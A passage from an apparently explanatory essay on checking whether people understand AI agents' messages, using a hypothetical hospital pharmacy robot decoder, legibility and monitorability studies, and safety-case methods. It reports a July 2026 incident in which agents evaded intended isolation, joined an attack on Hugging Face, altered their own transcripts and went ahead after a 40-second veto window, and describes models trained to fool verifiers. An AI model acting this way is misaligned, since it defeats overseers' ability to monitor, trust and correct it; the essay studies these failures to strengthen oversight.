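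Participants accepted the same number of wrong results with the new interface as with the original log. Their accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected two fewer correct results. With the original log, people who wrongly accepted a result were noticeably less sure than people who rightly accepted one, so a colleague could have treated their doubt as a warning. With the new interface, the two groups were about equally sure.

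With 12 people, all of this is tentative. The researchers report effects as Hedges' g, a difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large:

- For accuracy, g was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94.
- For the time taken to reject a wrong result, g was −0.65, with an interval from −1.54 to 0.12.
- For confidence when accepting a wrong result, g was 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88.

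Only the last interval excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The evidence that people found errors faster is therefore weaker than the evidence that they became more confident in their mistakes.

Two features of the design matter for anyone building a screen for glosses. The researchers based the checklist on the agent's own log, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as done got a green tick, and they suspect that these ticks added to the false confidence. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task again themselves, which a supervisor can't do with a robot's message. This may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

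### Training models to be easy to check

Developers can train the model that writes the text instead of improving the reader's tools. This idea was new in 2024, and its first result was encouraging. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained only to get school mathematics right wrote solutions that people struggled to judge in 45 seconds. They then trained small "verifier" models to recognise wrong solutions. The large model learned to play a helpful role, with rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a sneaky role, with rewards for wrong solutions that fooled it.

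Over several rounds, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly, although the training had used no human judgments of the solutions. People also became worse at spotting the sneaky solutions, but that result came from a pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed. The more legible helpful model solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness.

Later work has mostly replaced human readers with models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. Across 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, more accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, but the correlation was only −0.39. The most accurate model ranked 11th for usefulness, and the third most accurate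 ranked first. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), a model's reasoning had to make sense to several listener models, and a separate model scored its legibility. Training for correctness alone again lowered the score, by 2.1 points.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) objects that the 2024 method optimises how legible the reasoning is, not whether the conclusion is true. The training rewards did include correctness, because the answers to school problems are known. An invented protocol has no answer key, so developers who trained robots to send messages that a verifier found convincing would lose that safeguard.

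### What a reviewer adds to a decoder

Suppose that the pharmacy's decoder misreads 2% of messages and that a reviewer catches 90% of the visible misreadings. A misreading is visible if the gloss is garbled or conflicts with other evidence, such as a camera picture, a drawer's stock record or a robot heading the wrong way. If every misreading is visible, the reviewer misses 10% of them, so 0.2% of messages remain misread. If the reviewer sees only a fluent false gloss for each misread message, none of the misreadings is visible and the full 2% remain.

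Real traffic will lie somewhere in between. Write m for the decoder's error rate, v for the share of misreadings that are visible, and c for the share of visible ones that the reviewer catches:

error rate after review = m × (1 − v × c)

| Visible share of misreadings | Error rate after review | Misreadings left in 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 50% | 1.1% | 110 |
| 0% | 2.0% | 200 |

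In the middle row, training the reviewer to catch every visible misreading instead of 90% of them would reduce the number left from 110 to 100. Making every misreading visible to the reviewer, without that training, would reduce it to 20.

The 90% figure is also generous. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong results (54%) with either interface. Even if the judgments were independent, a sample this small would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 33% to 74%. At a rate of 54%, the reviewer would leave 0.9% of messages misread even if every misreading were visible.

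The hospital might add a second tool, for instance a language model that reads each gloss and warns the reviewer about suspicious ones. Suppose that half of the misreadings are visible and that the tool also catches 90% of these, independently of the reviewer. Then

error rate after both = m × [ (1 − v) + v × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) ]

where c₁ and c₂ are the catch rates of the reviewer and the tool. Of the 200 misreadings, 100 are invisible to both. The reviewer leaves 10 of the visible ones and the tool reduces these to 1, so 101 remain. The second tool has removed 9 misreadings. A third and a fourth of the same kind could remove only one more between them.

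If the second tool gets different evidence, such as the drawers' own temperature and leak sensors, and catches 90% of whatever the reviewer missed, it reduces the 110 misreadings to 11. It removes 99 misreadings, while the first tool removes only 9 despite also having a 90% catch rate.

Shared blind spots are easy to create by accident. A model that summarises the glosses starts from the same false sentences as the reviewer, and the green ticks in the oversight study repeated the agent's mistakes. Similar models may also share weaknesses. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the model it was checking, the verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds of training. They suspect that a model can more easily predict the mistakes of a checker that resembles it, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

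These are averages over all messages, and the share of misreadings that become visible will differ by kind of message. If the decoder misreads "lift 2 free" as "lift 3 free", the next robot to arrive will probably expose the mistake. But the supervisor's screen will show nothing unusual if the decoder reads a report of a slow leak inside a closed drawer as "lift 2 free".

### Whose understanding should count

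Expert understanding is the best candidate for the standard because an expert can test whether a gloss is true, while lay users and reviewers with tools can only judge whether it is credible. The expert can swap messages in the simulator, stage a leak or rerun the robots with part of a message removed, and the results can show how often the decoder misleads people about each kind of message. Experts who only read the glosses are not much less likely to be misled than other readers. For example, researchers who had studied the indirect-object circuit overlooked its failures on romantic gifts because they looked at averages.

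Experts are also expensive. At five minutes each, the pharmacy's 10,000 messages would take 833 hours every four weeks, or the full working time of about five engineers. Five minutes is hardly enough for a single swap test. The engineers who know the code best often built it, so a hospital that relies on them alone has to take their word that the code is safe.

The argument for lay understanding is accountability. A patient who received the wrong medicine is entitled to ask why, and can't dispute an answer that only the manufacturer's engineers can follow. The law already places some duties of this kind on the people who run such systems. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish understanding a system's overall patterns from understanding the reason for one decision, and the patient needs the second rather than a general account of the protocol.

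Lay users can also know things that experts don't. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the price. Only the user could say whether that was true, but only two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption. A patient who reads "penicillin, drawer 12, ward 6" may be the only person in the hospital who knows they are allergic to it. But people without expert knowledge accepted roughly half of the wrong answers in the exam study, whatever explanation they saw. The hospital should give patients an explanation they can understand, but it shouldn't count a patient's acceptance as a safety check.

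Only understanding with the help of tools scales. No hospital will pay engineers to study every message about a lift, and people are at least faster at agreeing with a clear display than at working through a raw log. But the reviewer's reliability depends on the decoder, the display and the evidence behind them, so the hospital has to measure the whole combination. Experts can supply the test material by planting wrong readings of messages whose true meaning they have established in the simulator.

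Catching 29 independent planted misreadings without a miss would support a claim that supervisors catch at least 90% of them, because the chance of such a run would be under 5% if the true rate were lower. The claim would cover only that kind of misreading, so leaks, warm refrigerators and blocked fire exits would each need their own 29. Staff could plant them all in an afternoon, but the supervisors would then be on the alert. At a realistic rate of one every three days, 29 would take nearly three months.

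## Records of what real agents have written to each other and to themselves

A log of what the robots actually sent avoids two problems with planted misreadings, which put supervisors on the alert and cover only hazards that somebody thought of. The log contains the situations that arose, in their real proportions, so the pharmacy could use it to count hazard reports and see how far the robots' messages have moved from the test set. But it doesn't include the correct reading of each message, so a reader has to work out the meaning from the message itself and a partial record of what happened next.

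In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI cyber-security test contacted each other through a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how they tried to understand the record. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

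### Three people and a million entries

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits.

| Part of the record | Size | How they read it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on the board | About 63,000 | Sorted them by text patterns, traced some to their senders, read many by hand |
| Files on the board | 5,855, split over a million entries | Decoded 4,489, opened or ran far fewer |
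| Agents' transcripts, with their written reasoning | About 1,300, often millions of tokens each | Had a model search all of them, read selected passages |
| Other entries in the same storage | 18.8 million | Checked a random sample that a model drew |

Three people reading for ten hours a day would have had about ten seconds for each message and no time for the transcripts. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. These analysis agents searched the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, listed the passages that seemed relevant and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators spot-checked as far as they could.

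The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. It was also an awkward choice of reader because about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but doubt they would have caught it.

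They think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and they are less confident in this account than in their accounts of simpler incidents. They also say nobody could have covered so much material in the time without AI help. METR expects a full investigation of such an incident to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

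### Words that the investigators misread

Most of the messages were English words and abbreviations joined by underscores. The first one on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The sender was asking for ideas about a task it had concluded was impossible. Wijk and colleagues note that such messages look hard to understand out of context, but other agents often seemed to understand them immediately. They suggest that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks.

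During their first two visits, the investigators took "PHASEONE" for a phase of some joint project. On the third, they learned that it was an agent's name. Their first reading was sensible, and nothing in the wording of a message would have exposed the mistake. It would have affected every message that contained the name, including many of the hundreds of assignments that one agent of that name sent out. Because errors can cluster in this way, a long run of apparently good readings is weak evidence of understanding.

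The investigators say they don't know what one agent meant by "binding the forge", and they infer from context that "oracle" meant useful information from an experiment. When they paraphrased an agent's reasoning, they put the doubtful parts in angle brackets, sometimes writing only "unknown" inside them. They left out one passage because a paraphrase would have suggested that they understood it more precisely than they did.

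This is a manual version of a decoder that abstains, and it is good practice. It matters more here because OpenAI limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, while the private version had over 100. The public therefore sees most of the agents' reasoning only as a gloss, which it can't check against the original.

### What an average over 70,000 messages would have shown

Suppose that somebody had scored the readability of everything on the board and taken the mean. The result would have depended first on what counted as one message. Agents split files into pieces, so the board held about 970,000 pieces of files for the days under investigation and about 70,000 ordinary messages. If a judge gives every file or piece of a file 0% and every ordinary message 100%, the mean is below 7% when each entry counts once. It is about 93% when each file counts once. (Both figures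 leave out about 75,000 entries that the investigators could not classify.)

On the last day, some agents began to attach cryptographic signatures to their messages after cases of mistaken identity. One planned to sign only high-stakes messages, such as those giving or acknowledging permission to go ahead. The investigators counted 429 signed messages, about 0.6% of the ordinary messages, excluding files. If a judge had found all 429 unreadable and every other ordinary message perfectly clear, the mean intelligibility score would have been 99.4%. A random sample of 100 messages would have had a 54% chance of containing no signed message.

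The mean score would not have revealed the PHASEONE mistake either, because a judge of readability has no reason to mark down a word that makes sense.

Wijk and colleagues weighted messages by their influence, which is more useful than averaging. For each stretch of a transcript, a model picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. The model rated each of those the agent had read from 1 to 5 by how much it changed what the agent did next. The investigators squared the ratings, so that a 5 counted 25 times as much as a 1. By this measure, a small share of the messages accounted for most of the influence, and the most important item on the board was a bundle of code.

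On the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files concerned the attack, compared with about 90% of the messages that the model rated as highly important.

The pharmacy could copy this method. Staff could rank a month's messages by how much the receiving robots changed course, and an engineer could study the top hundred. Unlike harm weights, these rankings would come from the log itself. But they would measure influence on robots, not harm to patients, so a report of a leak that every other robot ignored would rank last. The ratings in the investigation were also a model's judgments, and the database behind them contained about 110,000 messages, more than the agents seem to have sent. The investigators suspect that it included failed attempts to post.

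Their estimates of when agents acted were usually accurate, but some were far off. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and predicted each. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The known times were bunched together, which made the test easier than the real task. The investigators warn that where known times are sparse, an estimate may be off by hours, enough to make a reply seem to come before the question.

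### Scoring the reasoning that models write

The transcripts also contained the agents' written reasoning. Researchers have measured how readable such text is in larger samples, and they mostly report averages.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, used two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to grade reasoning from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text in the language of the question, without help. Coverage is whether the text contains every step a person would need to reach the same answer. The paper reports mean grades as a percentage of the maximum.

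| Model that wrote the reasoning | Legibility, graded by Pro | Legibility, graded by Flash | Coverage, graded by Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 99.6% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 93.6% | 95.3% |

The researchers call the differences between models mostly negligible, but Qwen3's shortfall in legibility grew from 2.7 points to 6.4 when they changed the grader. They used the second grader to check whether Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own writing. Since both graders are Gemini models, the check can't rule out a preference for the family's style.

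The paper doesn't report what share of the texts was hard to read, but the means allow a rough estimate. No text got a legibility grade below 2. Qwen3's mean of 97.3% implies that 10.7% of its texts were less than fully understandable if all of those got a 3, or 5.3% if they all got a 2. That range, roughly one in 20 to one in nine, is more useful than the mean to an overseer who needs to know how often the reasoning will be hard to follow.

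The study also can't show whether readability falls on harder problems. Emmons and colleagues used difficult benchmarks in science, mathematics and puzzles, kept only the correct answers, and didn't compare easier questions with harder ones. They filtered the answers because hard problems can confuse a model and muddle its reasoning, and they wanted to measure transparency separately from ability. Each model's mean therefore covers only the problems it solved and leaves out the muddled cases, which a supervisor would most want to follow.

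To check the grader, the researchers took good reasoning and encoded it, replaced words with nonsense or deleted steps, and the grades fell as expected. They didn't test whether people could follow the texts that got top marks. They acknowledge that the scores may overestimate how well people could monitor models outside benchmarks.

A judge that has to use the reasoning, like the weaker models of Roytburg and colleagues, can be stricter than one that grades it. A correct answer also does not imply readable reasoning. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, researchers trained small models on mathematics under different conditions. Several conditions, especially those with a lot of randomness in word choice, produced high accuracy but strange reasoning with nonsensical fragments.

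Developers' reports on newer models are less reassuring than the 2025 averages. *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's finding of some increase in illegible reasoning in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with the company's other recent models. Little of it was wholly unreadable. The usual problem was occasional passages so compressed that they were hard to follow, including one from a mathematics problem. The developer's judgment of how often and in what way readability fails is closer to what an overseer needs than an average score.

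OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that monitorability, or how well someone can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, declined compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, the decline was substantial and held for most lengths of output. This suggests that the method used on the July record, which relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to explain their messages, would work less well on newer models. The decline doesn't show that Astra's reasoning is harder to read, because monitorability can also fall when every sentence stays readable but the sentences leave out more.

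### Failures that nobody noticed

Investigators can learn only from the failures they find in a record. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for known signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. For the third visit, the investigators received about 1,200 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for any use of the board, which led to major revisions of the report.

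The investigators checked the larger set with a method that any log reader could copy. They drew 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent look for the author of each, and it found a likely author for 99. Even with one miss, this result supports a coverage of at least 95% at the usual confidence level. The check shows that the collection is nearly complete, but it did not test whether anyone understood the messages.

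Searches for behaviour inside the transcripts were less reliable. An early search for deception missed that some agents had altered entries in their own transcripts. The investigators discovered this in follow-up work and wrote a dedicated search, which found alterations in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, and still missed several cases. All the alterations they saw were small, obvious tests, though they can't exclude subtler ones. Searches for rare behaviour also returned false hits. A search for agents that had thought of alerting a human returned ten cases, of which three to six were real.

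Two readers who work separately can estimate how much both have missed. Suppose that two engineers look for misreadings in the same month of the pharmacy's log. One finds 20, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The first engineer has therefore caught 12 of the second's 15, or 80%, so the 20 are probably about 80% of the total:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25

Between them, the two engineers have found 23 misreadings, so about two remain. This estimate assumes that the engineers miss things independently and that every misreading could be noticed. If the decoder translated a message about a slow leak in a closed drawer as "lift 2 free", and nobody opened the drawer that month, neither engineer could have listed the error. If the readers were two copies of the same model, shared blind spots would make the estimate too low.

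OpenAI at least had both the agents' messages and their reasoning. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, says to expect failures when agents interact, including communication that drifts until humans can no longer read it. It also warns that some failures arise between organisations, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. If the pharmacy's robots dealt with a supplier's delivery robots, the pharmacy's log would contain the supplier's messages without the reasoning or sensor readings behind them.

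### Readable sentences that leave out what mattered

In one example from the grading instructions of Emmons and colleagues, a model must find the length of the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. The model's whole reasoning is "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." It gets full marks for legibility but 2 out of 4 for coverage, because the reasoning doesn't show where the 25 came from.

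Coverage is an attempt to measure omission, and it works in this example because anyone who knows geometry can list the missing steps. The researchers point out that the grading model's own ability determines which steps it expects to see. For a robot's message, there may be no list of expected content. "Going to drawer 12" is legible, and a grader who doesn't know about the leak in drawer 12 has no reason to think anything is missing.

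In the July record, one agent sent the others a high-stakes proposal and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it. It then noted that there had been no veto and went ahead. The note was clear and true, but it left out that the agent had allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Another agent reported acting on a signed authorisation, although it seems never to have checked the signature. Wijk and colleagues could see both omissions because they had the transcripts as well as the messages.

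Summaries can omit just as much. An analysis agent's account of one episode did not make clear that the conduct was plainly deceptive, and the investigators say this made the account substantially misleading. They had a second analysis agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern.

Comparing texts that ought to agree can expose some of these gaps without an answer key. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. A grader who saw only one of the arguments could have given it full marks, because the problem appeared only when the researchers compared the two.

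The pharmacy's log contains many such pairs. If the screen shows "lift 2 free" while another robot reports that it is waiting outside lift 2, at least one of the glosses is wrong or incomplete, and a program can flag the conflict within seconds. This would work best for lifts and corridors, which several robots use at once. Usually only one robot detects a leak inside a closed drawer, so there may be no second message to compare.

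## What a safety case needs before it can claim that messages are understood

If only one robot detects a leak inside a closed drawer, the supervisor may have to decide from a single gloss whether to stop a robot. The hospital must decide beforehand which glosses supervisors may rely on. Engineers make such decisions with a safety case, a structured argument that British regulation requires in nuclear energy, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021).

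### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a trustworthy fact, such as a set of test results, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. In the pharmacy, the claim could be that the decoder misreads at most 0.1% of hazard reports. The evidence could be a record of 2,995 correct readings in a row, and the argument would be the calculation that links the two. A large claim is split into smaller ones until evidence directly supports each of them.

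Lee and colleagues also explain why this method is harder to apply to AI. Traditional safety cases rely on engineers building a system to a specification and on the system staying the same after approval. AI developers discover many of a system's abilities only after training, and they often have no agreed right answers to test against. An outside supplier may also update a model without the owner's control. The pharmacy could have all of these problems, since nobody designed the robots' code, there is no dictionary for it, and another company may maintain the decoder.

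In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed a stricter kind of safety case in which every step of the reasoning should be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the smaller claims are. Suppose the staff show that supervisors correctly read reports of leaks, warm refrigerators and blocked fire exits, and conclude that supervisors correctly read all hazard reports. That follows only if there are no other hazards. The staff would have to add this premise to the case as a "side claim" and support it, perhaps with the hospital's incident records. If they can't support it yet, it stays in the case as a visible gap.

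Evidence must also distinguish the claim from its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

support = [ P(e | c) − P(e | not c) ] / [ P(e | c) + P(e | not c) ]

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for evidence that is about as likely either way, and negative for evidence against the claim.

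By this measure, the decoder's 98% average is almost no evidence of how well it reads hazard reports. That average is about as likely if the decoder misreads every hazard report as if it misreads 0.1% of them. Only 10 of the 10,000 test messages are hazard reports, so the two cases differ by about 10 errors in a total of 200. Chance alone typically moves that total by about 14, and nobody knew the error rate on routine messages beforehand.

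Ten correct hazard readings rule out a decoder that misreads every hazard report, but they barely distinguish an error rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. The probability of ten correct readings is 0.990 at the lower rate and 0.904 at the higher, which gives a support of 0.05. After 299 correct readings, the support is 0.87. Bloomfield and Rushby usually advise a rough judgment of low, medium or high instead of a number, but to make even that judgment, the staff have to ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false.

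A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine part of the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A log of misread leaks would rebut the claim that the decoder reads leaks correctly. Discovering that all the test reports came from one ward would undercut it. People who build a case for a system tend to look for reasons to approve it, so Bloomfield and Rushby want them to search for defeaters systematically, for example by writing a second case for the opposite conclusion.

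Bloomfield and Rushby call a safety case indefeasible when its builders have addressed every doubt they could identify and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. When someone raises a defeater (a reason to doubt the case), the builders can show that it is wrong, change the system or the case to address it, or openly accept it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this approach to a claim that monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within a day.

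The framework doesn't specify how much confidence is enough, so practitioners have to propose thresholds for each system. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one shortcut, a proposal to write confidence as x|y, where x is the number of defeaters resolved and y is the total number. A case with two of its three defeaters resolved would score 2|3. This score has the same flaw as mean accuracy, because it counts every defeater equally when the unresolved one may be fatal. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which builds on Assurance 2.0, likewise argues that no single measurement can capture confidence.

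### Testing whether the person who decides understands

A good safety case doesn't prove that the person who signs it understands it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that this gap is growing, because organisations are under pressure to decide quickly and increasingly use AI to write documents that look coherent whether or not anyone understands them. Under their method, published in August 2026, the person who decides has to understand four things. For the chief pharmacist, these would be:

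- **The safety justification**, meaning the claims, arguments and evidence.
- **The system in its context**, meaning the robots, the decoder, the wards and the staff.
- **The decision**, including what happens to patients if it is wrong.
- **The choice of decision**, meaning why the hospital is considering this one and not an alternative, such as keeping human porters.

A mistake about the last can make the other three useless, because the pharmacist may understand the answer to the wrong question perfectly.

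The method also requires a written, four-part justification for why the available understanding is enough. The first part, internal coherence, requires the argument to be logically valid and survive the search for defeaters. The second, tethering, requires the claims to rest on evidence of known origin. The third lists the case's "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not literally true but are true enough for the decision. One example would be treating hazard readings as independent trials, though that might not be true enough if misreadings cluster. The fourth, external coherence, requires the case to agree with outside sources or explain why it differs.

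The decision-maker then writes a personal statement, whose main claim is that they understand enough to make this decision. For each part of the case, they state whether they could defend it themselves or are trusting someone else, and why that trust is justified. They support the statement by demonstrating five abilities. The tests below are invented for the pharmacy.

| Ability | Possible test for the chief pharmacist |
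|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the staged hazard reports support the limit on the decoder's error rate |
| Explain | Describe to a patient, in plain words, why the robots may carry chemotherapy drugs |
| Predict | Forecast how the decoder will do on a new ward, then compare the forecast with a simulation |
| Challenge | Find the flaw that a colleague has planted in a computer-written summary of the case |
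| Revise | Explain how the case would have to change after the robots are trained again |

The statement includes a register of what the decision-maker does not understand. Each entry records how well they understand the item and whether the decision depends on understanding it. If only the decoder's measured error rate matters, the pharmacist may approve it without knowing how its network works internally. But if that error rate comes entirely from staged leaks, and the pharmacist doesn't know how those differ from real ones, they have to find out, justify relying on someone who knows, or withhold approval.

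### What the two trials showed

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. The company wanted an AI agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write its robots' software. For 12 weeks, a team of four played the roles of expert and decision-maker, with support from a team leader and the method's developer.

They started from a published safety case in which Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argued that Gemini lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue its own goals covertly. RobotCorp couldn't rely on this case because it assumed Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't buy with the model. The case also covered only severe harm, which Barrett and colleagues took to mean losses of more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. A hospital would face the same problem with a decoder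 that its supplier had tested in another organization's pharmacy.

The analysis led the team to widen the system to include code checks and physical limits on the robots, and to replace the decision to deploy the agent with a decision to fund more controls and evidence. They examined four candidate simplifications and accepted none as true enough. They also compared their case with guidance on human employees who turn against their employer, and realised that they had not considered whether an AI might manipulate staff.

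The resulting case was far from complete. The team listed 18 defeaters and had resolved only one, by withdrawing the assumption it attacked. They had not gathered evidence for the new controls. Their main claim was that the probability of unacceptable harm over three months was below 1 in 10,000, but they had not derived that number. The draft allowed 1 in 40,000 for all harm from scheming, then assigned the whole allowance to one of the two routes to such harm. The researchers marked the division between routes as unfinished, but this error would have to be corrected before the case could be approved.

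In the second trial, the researchers sketched how the method would apply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. The method still helped the researchers find weakly justified steps, but the evidence was more theoretical because the argument concerns a whole class of future systems rather than one that engineers can measure.

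The researchers devised tests of all five abilities for each of the four things a decision-maker must understand, but nobody took them, so it remains unknown whether people who pass make better decisions. The trials do show that the method helps a team find gaps in a case, and that writing the personal statements made team members admit to gaps in their own understanding. Prediction would be the easiest ability to check, because a simulator can show whether a forecast was right. Barrett and colleagues suspect that it will be particularly important for decision-makers to demonstrate this ability.

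### The right gloss for the right reader

The supervisor who reads the glosses needs a different argument from the chief pharmacist who approves the system. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers a template for such arguments. It requires an explanation to use the right method, have the right format and appear in the right context, which includes the time, the setting and the audience.

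The supervisor needs a method that translates individual messages faithfully, since a general account of the code would not help during a leak. The translation must appear on the ward's screen, not in an engineer's office, before the robot carries the drug any further. It might work best in plain English, with the hazard, drug and drawer first. A patient who wants to know why a medicine came late would need an explanation of that one delivery, probably the next day.

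Ward and Habli illustrate the template with a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second recommends a diagnosis from the map. Clinicians can't see how either network works, but they can read the map, and their own diagnoses follow similar steps. Ward and Habli consider this faithful by definition at the level of the whole system, because the second network does work from the map. The design doesn't prove that clinicians and the second network notice the same features in the map.

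The pharmacy's decoder lacks this advantage because the receiving robot acts on the original message, not the gloss. The designers could change that by sending the robot only the gloss. A false gloss would then mislead the robot too, and staff might notice when it went to the wrong drawer. The robots would probably lose some speed, and the designers would have to restrict further training so that the robots didn't turn the English sentences into a new private code.

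### A safety case for the pharmacy robots

A short safety case for the supervisor's reading of hazard reports could begin with this claim:

*For the next 12 months, on wards 1 to 6, with the current versions of the robots and the decoder, the supervisor will misread or miss at most 1% of hazard reports.*

The claim covers only hazards that the robots report. Hazards that they fail to detect or mention need a case of their own. Four smaller claims support it:

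| Smaller claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The staff know what the robots' hazard reports mean | Tests in which engineers swap messages in a simulator and check that the receiving robots react as the stated meaning predicts |
| The decoder misreads at most 0.1% of hazard reports | 2,995 correct readings of staged reports, spread over hazards, drugs and wards |
| The supervisor misreads or misses at most 0.9% of correctly decoded reports | 332 reports planted during ordinary shifts, each leading the supervisor to stop the right robot in time |
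| The conditions of use match the tests | A record of software versions and wards, and regular comparison of staged reports with real ones |

A side claim has to rule out other ways of failing, such as a frozen screen or an altered log.

If these hold, the main claim follows. The supervisor can go wrong only if the decoder misreads the report or the supervisor mishandles a correct gloss, so the overall error rate is at most 0.1% + 0.9% = 1%. Testing each part at 95% confidence is enough to support the overall claim at 95% confidence, because if the overall rate were above 1%, at least one part would exceed its limit and have at most a 5% chance of passing its test.

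The human test is the hard part. Simulated reports are quick to produce, but planting 332 reports among those that supervisors receive at work, at one every three days, would take 2.7 years. Three months of planting would give about 29 reports, enough to support a limit no lower than about 10%. The overall limit would then be about 10.1%, or 13 of the roughly 130 hazard reports in a year, which is too high for any hospital to justify approving the robots.

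For leaks, sensors in the drawers would provide better protection than the messages. If 299 staged leaks all set off the alarm, the staff could claim that the sensors miss at most 1% of leaks. A leak goes unnoticed only if both the sensor and the supervisor miss it. If their failures are independent, that happens for at most about 0.1% of reported leaks (10.1% × 1%). Otherwise, the limit is still 1%, because the sensors alone miss no more than that. RobotCorp's draft case included a similar backstop, physical limits on the robots that would hold even if its software was faulty.

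Three defeaters would be obvious from the start.

**The original test set had too few hazard messages.** Even with no errors, its 10 hazard reports would leave open an error rate of up to 26%, which undercuts the claim about the decoder. The staged reports answer most of this objection, but staged leaks may not represent real ones well. The staff can reduce that doubt by checking every real hazard report against what they find in the drawer.

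Suppose a cancer ward opens in the fifth month, with drugs the robots have never carried. None of the earlier readings came from that ward, so they can't support a claim about it. The case has to exclude the ward until the staff have run tests there, and until then the robots have to keep out or use simpler signals. After an update to the robots or the decoder, the earlier readings can't support a claim about any ward. RobotCorp's draft dealt with updates by removing the agent's right to merge code until the new version had passed its tests. The pharmacy could likewise suspend hazard reporting in the invented code until the updated system passes.

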